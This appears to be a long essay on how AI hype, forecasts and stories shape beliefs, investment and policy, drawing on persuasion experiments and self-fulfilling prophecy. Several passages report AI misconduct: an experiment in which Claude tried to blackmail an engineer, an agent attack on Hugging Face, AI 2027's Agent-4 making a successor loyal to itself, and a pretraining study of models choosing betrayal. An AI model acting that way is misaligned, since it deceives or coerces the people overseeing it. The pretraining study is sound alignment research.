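In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi judged the January essay by its content. He objected to parts of it but came away mildly more favourable to Anthropic. Judging by content is a reasonable way to treat an author who has a stake in the subject and may know things that outsiders don't.

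### Why debunking isn't enough

In *Why We Fear AI* (2025), Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer harshly criticise the AI industry, but they think that calling things hype misses much of the danger. A critic who says that AI can't do an illustrator's job may be right about the quality of the pictures, but the illustrator's client may buy them anyway because they are cheap, or use them to negotiate a lower fee. Employers have often introduced machines that made worse goods at a lower price. On this view, proving that a machine is mediocre won't protect workers, who should ask who controls the technology and how it affects their bargaining power.

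titotal's example of the mouldy apartment block supports this reply, since the developer made a profit while the tenants lived with the mould. The reply is better than simple debunking because it doesn't depend on AI staying bad, and it would apply even more strongly if AI became good. But it barely addresses the benefits. For example, a cheap diagnosis that is slightly worse than a doctor's would help someone who can't see a doctor, even though it would be a loss for someone who can.

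Morris's 2026 framework lists hype alongside doom, denial and normalcy. The grouping is useful because people who reject one often adopt another. A critic who catches a company exaggerating may start to deny that its product can do anything, as Marcus came close to doing when he predicted that AI agents would probably remain demonstrations for years. Someone tired of predictions of doom may decide that AI is a normal technology, like spreadsheets, and be unprepared if it isn't.

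One piece of writing can also fit several of the four labels. Altman promises enormous change and reassures readers that it will feel normal, which lets him appeal both to investors who want a revolution and to voters who don't. Amodei warns against doom as a style of thinking while describing disasters that many people would call doom. So the labels are better for sorting claims than for sorting people. Each label can also be correct about a particular claim. For example, a normal outcome may be the best forecast for office software over the next two years and a very bad forecast for AI research over the next ten.

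### Three promises and what happened

Hype is easiest to judge when an advocate has named a date. For comparison, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. A promised technology can arrive well before it benefits the public. Amodei made this distinction in a footnote, writing that AI could surpass everyone within 1–2 years while many of its effects on society took a few years longer. The distinction is fair, and it also applies to his own promises.

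In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months (between June and September 2025), and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. In January 2026 he wrote that AI was writing "much of the code at Anthropic", and that some of the best engineers he knew had handed over almost all of their coding to it. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* claimed in June 2026 that AI wrote "most of the code at major AI companies".

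"Much" and "most" are too vague to show whether the share had reached 90%. They are also a company head's own claims, and AI companies use AI far more than ordinary firms do. His prediction was too early by at least a year if he meant all the world's code, but much closer if he meant the code at companies like his. He was right about the direction and the general speed at a time when many people doubted both.

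The benefit to anyone else is harder to see. A programmer who now checks AI-written code instead of typing her own isn't necessarily producing more software that people want. The METR study that found speed-ups of only 1.04x to 1.2x suggests that AI can write a large share of the code without saving a large share of the work. Users would notice if programs became better or cheaper, but the prediction didn't cover that.

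Altman made the second promise, that "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights." He was right about technical ability. In January 2026 Amodei reported progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and by September Alberto cited an AI solution to Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations that describe flowing fluids. Mathematicians need time to check such a proof, but whether the prediction was right doesn't depend on this one result.

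Altman's promise was also easy to keep, because almost any discovery counts as a "novel insight". Amodei's 2024 essay had already praised AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, for solving problems that decades of careful human work had not. A sceptic could call this an insight too and say that Altman had promised something that already existed. His defenders would answer that AlphaFold is a specialised tool and that he meant more general systems, which is probably how most readers understood him.

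Altman made this prediction in an essay about faster scientific progress and a better quality of life. A solved problem about fluids may eventually help engineers, but it isn't a medicine, and it would take years to affect anyone but mathematicians. Readers who took the prediction as a promise of cures in 2026 read more into it than he wrote, although the essay encouraged them to.

The third promise was the boldest. In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI, meaning the country of geniuses, "could come as early as 2026". It doesn't appear to have arrived. In January 2026 he cited METR's estimate that one of Anthropic's models could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability, but his definition requires AI that can work for days or weeks. AI has improved quickly since then, and in September he wrote that progress had become drastically fast since the summer. But that month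 he still hoped to slow down before models reached critical levels of ability, and Outlook India reported that he thought AI was starting to improve itself, though not yet without human help.

He wasn't exactly wrong, since "could come as early as" gives only the earliest plausible date, but it is more revealing that this date moved. In October 2024 it was one or two years away, and fifteen months later he wrote that powerful AI could still be "as little as 1–2 years away". He also became more confident over that period, giving a very strong chance that it would arrive within the next few years. Updating a forecast this way is reasonable, but readers who noticed only the earliest year have already had to push it back once.

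His date for the cures has hardly changed. In 2024 he imagined a world that had defeated most diseases 7–12 years later, between 2031 and 2036. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, which gives the same period. But if powerful AI arrives a year or two after his earliest date, and the 5–10 years start only then, the period should now be later too. He may expect faster progress after powerful AI arrives, or he may think that the 5–10 years have already started with today's AI.

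Nobody can judge before 2031 whether that promise has been kept, and even cures that arrive on time may reach patients slowly. Amodei guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries within 5–10 years of powerful AI, so even if he is right, many people there would still be waiting for the rest.

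## Do stories about the future change what people believe?

Some readers remembered little from *AI 2027* except a year. Such cases suggest that accounts of the future affect people, but they don't show how much or for how long. The size and duration of the effect are part of what divides people who call fiction harmless from people who hold its writers responsible. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign what people read, because later differences between the groups probably come from the reading.

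### Getting lost in a story

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, tested whether being lost in a story, which they called *transportation*, affects what readers believe. In their main story, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl named Katie to death in a shopping mall. The story was based on a true account and did not argue for any position. Afterwards, students rated how absorbed they had been and said how common they thought stabbings were, whether psychiatric patients should be free to go out unsupervised, and whether the world was just.

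Across three experiments with 440 students in total, readers who were more absorbed in the story tended to give answers that fitted it, rating violence as more common and the world as less fair. They were also less critical. In one experiment, students circled anything in the text that rang false, and the more absorbed half made about four circles each on average, compared with more than ten for the less absorbed half.

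Absorbed readers might differ from bored ones in other ways, so these results don't show that absorption caused the beliefs. In a separate check with 50 students, Green and Brock found no sign that people who already held the beliefs were more easily drawn in. They then tried to control absorption, using a story about a boy and his dog who are stranded on an iceberg and refuse to eat each other. Some students read it normally, while others had to look for words too difficult for a child of about ten, which made them less absorbed. Both groups, and students who had not read the story, then rated statements about loyalty and friendship on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.50 for students who had not read the story, 4.65 for those who looked for difficult words, and 4.86 for those who read normally.

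One short story shifted ordinary readers' views by about a third of a point. The shift is small, but they read the story once, for course credit, and most already approved of loyalty.

### What the word "fiction" does

Green and Brock tested whether readers discount a story they know is invented, as people assume when they defend something as only a story. They told some students that Katie's story was a newspaper report and others that it came from a fiction magazine. In one experiment, they told a third group that it was a doctor's dream. The label made little difference to how absorbed or persuaded readers were.

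About a third of the students in each of these experiments got the label wrong or couldn't remember it. So before reading the iceberg story, the students had to mark whether it was fact or fiction. Nearly all of them then remembered the label, but it still made no difference.

That doesn't prove that labels never work. In one experiment, among students who remembered the label correctly, those who thought the story was true were more persuaded on two of four measures. In another, readers of a story labelled "fiction" were more persuaded on one measure. Braddock and Dillard (2016) combined dozens of experiments on stories and persuasion and also found mixed results when they compared fiction with non-fiction. Most likely, the word "fiction" has a weak effect or none, at least when a story is realistic.

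A fiction label might not do much, because readers learn from it that Katie didn't exist but not that malls are safe. Realistic novels contain a lot of accurate information about the world, so readers have to decide for themselves which parts to believe. The label "not a forecast" might work better because it is about how likely the events are, but someone who reads that Sable's route to power isn't a prediction may still conclude that an AI could take over easily. None of these experiments tested that label, so the people who attach it to scenarios are relying on common sense about its effect.

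### Two weeks later

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, found that a story's effect on readers' beliefs grew over two weeks, whereas the effect of most advertisements fades within days. They had 81 people in Cologne read either a control story or a 19-page story about a kidnapping, in which the characters make 16 claims about the real world. Each reader of the kidnapping story saw eight true claims and eight false ones, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Half the participants answered questions about these claims straight away, and the other half did so two weeks later.

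True statements in the story made no difference to readers' beliefs, presumably because readers held them already. False statements lowered agreement with the truth by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale straight after reading and by 0.61 points two weeks later. Whether a statement was true or false accounted for about 7% of the relevant variation in answers at first and 28% later. Readers were also slightly less sure of their answers at first, but this effect had mostly disappeared by the second test.

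Appel and Richter explain the growth as a *sleeper effect*. Readers remember a story's claims but gradually forget where they came from, so they lose their reason to doubt them. If that is right, a label could work at first but stop working two weeks later. But they didn't test the explanation, and they suggested that reminding people of the source before they answer might remove the effect. The evidence for the growth is a comparison between two groups of 29 readers, and it was only just statistically significant. Researchers have had trouble reproducing sleeper effects since psychologists first reported one among American soldiers in the 1940s.

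The basic finding, that stories shift beliefs shortly after people read them, is much more secure, and several teams have reproduced it with different stories. Braddock and Dillard found an average correlation of about 0.17 between reading a story and holding the beliefs that fit it, so reading the story accounts for about 3% of the differences in what people believe.

Researchers know much less about long-term effects. *Our House of Cards*, a paper on fiction and political beliefs, says that nearly all the research covers short-term effects. In a more recent review, Green and Appel (2024) say only that stories change people "at least temporarily".

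### Picturing an event makes it seem likelier

An account of the future can also affect readers by giving them something to picture. In Carroll's (1978) *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought him more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. Asking students to explain the event as well as imagine it made no further difference, so Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely simply because it has become easier to imagine.

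An event that is hard to imagine could seem less likely after someone tries to imagine it. Sherman, Cialdini, Schwartzman and Reynolds (1985) told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Imagining the illness made students think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

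This gives some support to Bostrom's suspicion that people dismiss futures that don't make good stories. Without learning anything about the real odds, readers may come to think an AI takeover more likely because they can picture armed robots, and a sudden, puzzling extinction less likely because they can't picture how it would happen.

Detail can mislead people in a similar way. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul to estimate the chances of events in the following year. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other group estimated the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. Both events together can't be likelier than the suspension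 alone, yet the typical estimate was 0.47% for both and 0.14% for the suspension.

In a study that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, students typically put the probability of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%. They put the probability of such a flood caused by an earthquake in California at 3.1%, although it can't be more likely than the first, which includes it. The earthquake supplies a cause, and people seem to judge how well the cause explains the flood when they should be judging how likely both are. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something was feasible, but could be highly misleading as a way to judge probabilities.

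These results matter for scenarios that put dates on future events, since a good one gives a cause for nearly every event. If the argument against fictional evidence is right, readers will overrate a detailed story, and professional forecasters did so here when the "story" was a single extra clause. But *AI 2027* also contains reasons and evidence, and readers who raise their estimates because of those aren't making a mistake.

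Psychologists have reproduced this error, known as the *conjunction fallacy*, many times, but they disagree about how fundamental it is. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* describes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such biases disappear if people are asked about frequencies. For example, people might be asked how many men out of 100 have had a heart attack, and how many have had one and are over 55, instead of the chance of each. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that this reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. Frequencies are harder to use for 2035, because it will happen only once. An author could still ask readers to imagine 100 ways the next decade might go and estimate how many include the story's main event.

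### Dystopias and political violence

The clearest experiments on frightening futures concern fiction for teenagers. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) ran three experiments with nearly 1,000 American adults and university students. Some participants read passages and watched clips from *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel government forces children to fight to the death until a rebellion begins. Others answered the questions without reading or watching anything first. Some of the experiments also had groups who saw *Divergent*, another dystopian series, clips from the violent *Fast & Furious* films, or a factual account of protests in Thailand.

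All of them then rated how far various actions are justified against a government that people see as unjust, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). These are the averages for the *Hunger Games* and no-media groups across all three experiments:

| Action | No media | *The Hunger Games* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Damaging property | 28 | 34 |
| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
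| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

The story had no effect on support for peaceful disobedience, which was already high, but it made people somewhat more tolerant of the other four. The average reader still thought armed rebellion was mostly unjustified. In an article for Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, Jones and Paris reported increases of about eight percentage points for both dystopian series in the first experiment. They also concluded that violent images alone don't explain the change.

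The third experiment was less convincing. The *Hunger Games* group differed from the group that saw nothing in the same direction as before, but no individual difference was clearly significant. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance because they count only changes in the expected direction. Participants answered soon after seeing the stories, so the results don't show how long the change lasted.

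Jones and Paris found no evidence for the common worry that dystopias make audiences cynical and passive. Trust in politicians and willingness to sign petitions or contact a representative hardly changed, and support for open debate rose slightly.

### Climate change and nuclear war

Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues (2020) had participants read a climate fiction story, either Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", about a drought in the American West, or Helen Simpson's satirical "In-Flight Entertainment". These readers became slightly more concerned about global warming than people who read something unrelated, and some of their related beliefs changed. A month later the differences were too small to detect. Appel and Richter found the opposite, though the two experiments measured different things. A reader may keep believing an odd claim about exercise because nothing contradicts it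 for two weeks, while news and conversation could soon reverse a change in climate views.

Outside experiments, readers choose their own books. Schneider-Mayerson's earlier survey of American climate fiction readers found that they were younger, more liberal and more worried about the climate than people who didn't read it. Many of these readers described feeling sad or helpless. Giving a climate story to random people in an experiment shows what effect it could have, but the people who buy it may already share its concerns and so change their minds least.

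A film can also raise concern while making its subject seem less likely. Lowe and colleagues (2006) questioned British cinemagoers before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film in which a new ice age arrives within days. Afterwards, viewers were more worried about climate change but thought it less likely to cause extreme events. They had trouble telling the science from the drama, so some may have recognised that the film was exaggerating and dismissed the sensible parts too. This gives campaigners a reason to avoid exaggeration even if they care only about results.

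William Adams and his colleagues polled Americans by telephone just before and just after the broadcast of *The Day After* and found little change in opinions about nuclear weapons or President Reagan's policies. Given the size of its audience, the film should have had a large effect if any film could. Weeks of publicity may have changed some minds before the first poll, and most Americans already thought nuclear war would be dreadful. The film could still have made them think about it more often, which a question about their opinions wouldn't detect.

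Research on *fear appeals*, messages that try to persuade by frightening people, is much larger. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples containing more than 27,000 people. On average, the frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour, taken together, by 0.29 standard deviations, which means the average person who received one was more persuaded than about 61% of the people who didn't. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do, and when they asked for a single act rather than a lasting habit. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening people reliably backfired.

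This is evidence against Pinker's worry that talk of catastrophe makes people give up, but most of these messages were about health, where people can act on a warning by quitting smoking or vaccinating a child. The results may not carry over to superintelligence, where an ordinary reader has no such obvious step to take. They do suggest that a frightening story will persuade more people if it also proposes something they can do.

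### Hopes and fears about AI

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked a representative sample of just over 1,000 people in the United Kingdom about eight common stories of what AI will do, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two, that AI would make life easier and that it would help people live longer, made people more excited than concerned. A quarter of the respondents thought AI meant robots. That idea may come partly from films, but people also see robots in news photographs and reports about factories. A survey taken at one time can show that a story is familiar, but not where people got it or whether it changed their minds.

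Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that news headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about the harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs. They were testing the common criticism that talk about extinction distracts people from present harms. In three online experiments, with analysis plans published in advance, 10,800 participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms, or stressed its benefits. Most respondents were much more worried about present harms to begin with.

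This is also one of the few experiments to include both hopeful and frightening headlines about AI. But a headline takes seconds to read and a film can take two hours, so the results are a weak guide to how *AI 2027* or *The Gentle Singularity* affects readers. Karnofsky's poll doesn't show this either, since it measured which hopeful futures people liked and not whether reading about them changed anyone's expectations.

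*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as though it were human, treats the result as evidence against the claim that individuals are distracted. It adds that governments, funders and regulators might be distracted even if the public isn't. Officials can worry about two problems at once, but the time and money they spend on one aren't available for the other.

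The claim about institutions needs its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of it into two steps. Talk of extinction would have to increase hype and investment, and the added hype would then have to draw attention away from present harms. The first step is doubtful because there is a simpler explanation. ChatGPT made people excited about AI, and the investment that followed made others worry about where it was leading. The second step doesn't necessarily follow either, since a company that attracts more investment has a more valuable reputation to protect, which gives it more reason to deal with harms that embarrass it.

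Future experiments on AI stories will have to separate the effect of the storytelling from the effects of the author's reputation and the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a study that gave each participating AI expert one of four passages at random, including a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and a more sober summary by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading textbook on AI. If experts reacted differently to these two, the vividness, Russell's reputation or the arguments themselves could explain it. A cleaner test would give everyone the same forecast and evidence, and change only whether the forecast is told as a story.

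### From a changed belief to a changed act

Nearly all of these experiments measured questionnaire answers rather than behaviour. Someone whose rating of armed rebellion rises from 20 to 27 may never take up arms, and someone who becomes more worried about AI may never mention it to a politician. Braddock and Dillard found a correlation of about 0.23 between stories and behaviour, slightly higher than the one for beliefs, but it came from only five studies.

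Imagining their own future can change what people do when the action is easy. In a study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), researchers visited homes in Arizona, where they told some residents about the advantages of cable television and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying those advantages. When the company later offered the service, about 47% of those who had imagined it subscribed, compared with about 20% of the others. The result is relevant to anyone who writes about how pleasant life with AI will be, but subscribing to cable is a small commitment.

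The best evidence that fiction changes more important behaviour comes from stories told over years. In the 1990s Radio Tanzania broadcast a soap opera about family planning and HIV, and for the first two years one part of the country received other programmes instead. Vaughan and colleagues (2000) found that people in the broadcast areas were more likely to adopt safer habits, such as having fewer sexual partners and using condoms. Listeners followed the same characters week after week, and the programme showed them what to do.

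A film about superintelligence usually offers neither of these. The political acts its makers hope for, such as voting for a candidate who will regulate AI, also depend on many other things. A year after *The Day After* aired, American voters re-elected Reagan in 49 of the 50 states. He won for many reasons, including a growing economy, so the result doesn't show that the film had no effect on voters, but the film didn't stop most of them from supporting him.

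## Can a prediction or story help bring about what it describes?

A story can alter events without changing most readers' opinions, if a few of those readers can build, fund or forbid what it describes. A *self-fulfilling prediction* helps cause what it predicts. An author whose forecast might be self-fulfilling has to consider the effects of publishing it, even if every line is accurate.

### A run on a bank

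In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton explained the idea with an invented bank that is sound and busy in 1932. A rumour spreads that it can't repay its depositors, and they queue to withdraw their savings before the money runs out. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so the rumour ruins a bank that would otherwise have survived.

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Predictions about Halley's comet can't do this because they don't change its orbit, but a false rumour that a bank is insolvent can cause a run that closes it. Merton noticed that people tend to learn the wrong lesson afterwards, since whoever spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof.

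Merton's real example was of white trade unionists who kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. After the First World War, thousands of unemployed Black workers, shut out of unions and many jobs, took work from employers whose staff were on strike. Merton argued that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, and pointed out that strikebreaking had almost disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black members. This is better evidence than a parable about a bank, though those industries may have differed in other ways.

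Forecasts about technology seldom fit Merton's definition exactly, because nobody knows at the start whether they are false. If publishing a prediction raises its chance of coming true from 30% to 50%, the prediction is partly self-fulfilling even though it was never simply false. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, lists later names for Merton's idea, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect", after the king whose father tried to escape a prophecy and so helped it come true.

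In a footnote, Merton described the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" or self-defeating prediction, which changes people's behaviour so that what it predicts doesn't happen. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments repaired their systems, little went wrong, and many people decided that the warning had been a hoax. It is hard to tell how much the repairs prevented, because countries that had done much less also had few serious failures.

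### Why accuracy isn't enough

Suppose that a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody expects it. For every 10 points of risk that a forecaster announces, people take precautions that remove 5 points of the real risk. If F is her forecast and R is the real risk, both in percentage points, then

R = 60 − F/2

Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if a forecaster says nothing, and each percentage point of risk she announces lowers the real risk by half a point. If she announces 60%, the real risk falls to 30%, half of what she forecast. Her forecast is accurate only if she announces 40%, because that lowers the risk by 20 points, from 60% to 40%. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy will announce 40%, which leaves people in more danger than if she had announced 60%. A campaigner who cares only about safety will announce 100% and bring the risk down to 10%, at least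 until people notice how often he exaggerates.

Two opposite forecasts about a bank can both come true. If everyone reads that the bank is safe, it survives, and if everyone reads that it will fail, it fails, so a newspaper can't use accuracy to choose which forecast to print.

The forecaster can avoid most of this trouble by saying how the risk depends on what people do. A forecast of "about 60% if nobody prepares, and about 30% if governments take these steps" can stay true whatever her readers decide. It's also more useful than a single number, because readers can see what they would gain by acting.

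### Promises that attract money

New technologies need money long before they work. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, wrote that promises about the future give scientific ventures much of their momentum, especially when investors have to keep paying before anyone has shown that the product is useful. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, introduced a field of research that treats such promises as both guesses about a technology and part of how people make it. A researcher promises a result, and funders pay because they want it or fear that a rival will get it first. The money pays for people who might deliver the result, and the researcher, having made the promise in public, has to produce something like it.

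Moore's law is probably the most familiar case. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chip companies and their suppliers came to plan around that rate, so each had a reason to be ready on time. Moore had noticed a real trend, and the industry's plans then helped it continue.

Promises change how hard people try to develop a technology, but not whether it is physically possible. Investors can pay for a trial of a cancer drug that turns out not to work. Nik Brown described people in the life sciences as "buffeted between cycles of hype and disappointment". Optimistic essays by the heads of AI companies could therefore help bring about the data centres they describe, but they would have much less influence over whether the cures follow.

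Some critics suspect that even independent forecasters' warnings help to sell AI. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus repeats his earlier charge that documents like *AI 2027* are "practically marketing materials" for companies that want investors to think AGI is close. It is hard to show that *AI 2027* had this effect, because investors were already funding these companies. OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion a few days before *AI 2027* came out.

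### Engineers and generals who quote stories

In his 1945 essay *As We May Think*, the American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined a desk where people could store their books and letters and link any item to any other. Hudson writes in *Sociology of Expectations* that Bush seems to have predicted the internet partly because he inspired people who built it. The clearest example is Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and built an early system of linked documents. He read the essay as a young man and later wrote to Bush to acknowledge its influence.

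Technology founders often mention novels and films. Elon Musk named SpaceX's landing platforms after spaceships in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. In May 2024, on the day OpenAI demonstrated a new talking assistant, Sam Altman posted the single word "her", which people took as a reference to the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an AI. Such references are weak evidence of influence, because a founder can decide on a product for commercial reasons and think of the film afterwards.

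In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI, by interesting many people in it and by being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been needling a critic, and other people and ideas contributed to that decision. But if he was even partly right, Yudkowsky's warnings helped speed up the development he was warning against. Some people who hear that a machine could take over the world will want to build it first.

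Military officials also borrow from stories. Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, collected examples from the American defence establishment. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the armed forces, used the term "Terminator conundrum" for the problem of knowing what is in the mind of an armed machine. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster, even if they decide badly.

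Reynolds worries that talk of Terminators encourages officials to believe that faster development means more safety, since no side wants to be without them. It may also draw attention from duller uses of AI that already affect who gets killed, such as sorting data to choose targets. He grants that fiction can help analysts break out of fixed ways of thinking. His examples show that officials use films to explain their fears, but not that the films caused the fears or the weapons. Opponents of the "Star Wars" missile defence programme gave it that nickname to make it sound like fantasy.

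### Stories of a race

Merton thought belief in an "inevitable" war could help cause one. Each government mistakes the other's defensive moves for offensive ones and responds by stockpiling weapons. The same could happen with AI if each government hears that the other is racing to develop it.

Suppose that two countries can each build AI carefully or race. Each scores 4 if both are careful and 2 if both race. A country that races alone scores 3, and one that is careful while the other races scores 0. If a country thinks there is a probability q that the other will be careful, then on average it will score

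- 4q if it is careful
- 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2, if it races.

Suppose two rivals are developing a technology, and being careful is better for each only if the chance that the other will also be careful is above two thirds. A leader who puts that chance at 70% will hold back. If a gripping account of the other side's secret data centre lowers the estimate to 60%, the same leader will race. The other side will see this and become more suspicious too.

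But if racing while the other country held back were worth 5, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, and stories would make no difference. People who blame stories for the race therefore assume that both governments would hold back if they trusted each other. Some officials doubt this, and others want the stories to have an effect. Beall (2025) told a House committee in June 2025 that he was "grateful" for the headlines about an AI race with China, because they had at least partly woken people up.

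### What officials made of *AI 2027*

Readers can act on a story even if its writers hope it won't come true. *AI 2027* acknowledges in a footnote that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of making a prediction come true. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they are "emphatically" not doing this and hope their story does not happen.

The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat (2025) published a conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, on 15 May 2025. A few days later, Douthat interviewed the American vice president, JD Vance, who said that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

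The critic se gyges quoted this exchange in *se gyges response to ai 2027* as evidence that the scenario had backfired. The critic argued that readers take the scenario as a warning about competition with China, because that competition drives most of the plot, and that Alexander's livelier rewriting may have made this worse. A commenter replied that American officials had been thinking about rivalry with China for over a decade, and that it was remarkable that a vice president considered a pause even conceivable.

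The commenter is right that Vance did not need a story to make him think about winning. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes his Paris speech of February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, in which he said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". His answer in May was less dismissive. *AI 2027* may have contributed to that, but Douthat had asked him about a case where AI was getting out of control, which invites a more cautious answer than a summit speech does.

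Members of Congress were also discussing these dangers by June 2025. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes the hearing where Beall spoke. Members asked about losing control of superintelligence and about automated AI research, and one raised an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. The article doesn't mention *AI 2027*, but thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* relays a report that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi opened by playing a clip from an older work of fiction, *The Matrix*, to warn about a rogue army of AIs.

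Kokotajlo himself addressed a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He didn't refer to his scenario in the five-minute talk, which he published afterwards in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He relied on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and compared the limited investigation that followed to being invited to Jurassic Park to look into one death but forbidden to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. He asked the government to make AI companies more transparent. He also wanted them to use less of their computing power for AI research, perhaps 10%, compared with around half in recent estimates. Writing *AI 2027* probably helped him get the invitation, but his former job at OpenAI mattered too.

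Nobody has documented a decision an official made because of *AI 2027*, and real events could also explain officials' interest in AI safety. Platformer attributed the Trump administration's new interest to a powerful new model. Even real events had a limited effect at first. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz found almost no substantive response in Washington in mid-September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and an appeal from more than 1,300 computer scientists. Trump told a reporter that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, only about failing to "win".

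### Machines that learn from stories about machines

Writing about AI may also affect how AI systems behave. Companies build language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. In *post-training*, the company uses examples and feedback to turn the model into a helpful assistant. The pretraining text includes research papers about AI that deceives its makers and descriptions of films in which computers betray their crews. According to the hypothesis of *self-fulfilling misalignment*, a model told that it is an AI assistant will draw on what it has learned about how AI behaves, so stories of treacherous AI will make it more likely to behave treacherously.

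Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by building models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns). They trained the first on about 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, including villains like HAL, by replacing about 9% of the documents. The third and fourth had the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which other AI models wrote as news articles, research papers, science fiction and film summaries. AIs behaved badly in dangerous situations in the third model's invented documents and well in the fourth's.

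The team then put the models through 4,174 imagined situations, each with a good and a bad choice. One came from *AI 2027*. In the story, Agent-4 tries to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to humans, and the models had to choose whether to do the same. The invented documents covered about two thirds of the situations, and the team kept the rest back to see whether the lessons carried over. Before post-training, the models made the bad choice this often:

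| What the model had read | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. Adding stories of bad AI raised the first score by six points and didn't affect the second. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the third model's 51% looks more like no preference than a preference for betrayal. The stronger evidence that existing writing about AI makes models behave worse is that removing it lowered both scores. But the team removed news, research and fiction together, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from novels and films.

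Post-training narrowed the gaps but did not close them. When the team also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text made the bad choice 34% of the time, and the one also trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned what it looks like. But when they added the bad examples only late in pretraining, the harm could persist after post-training.

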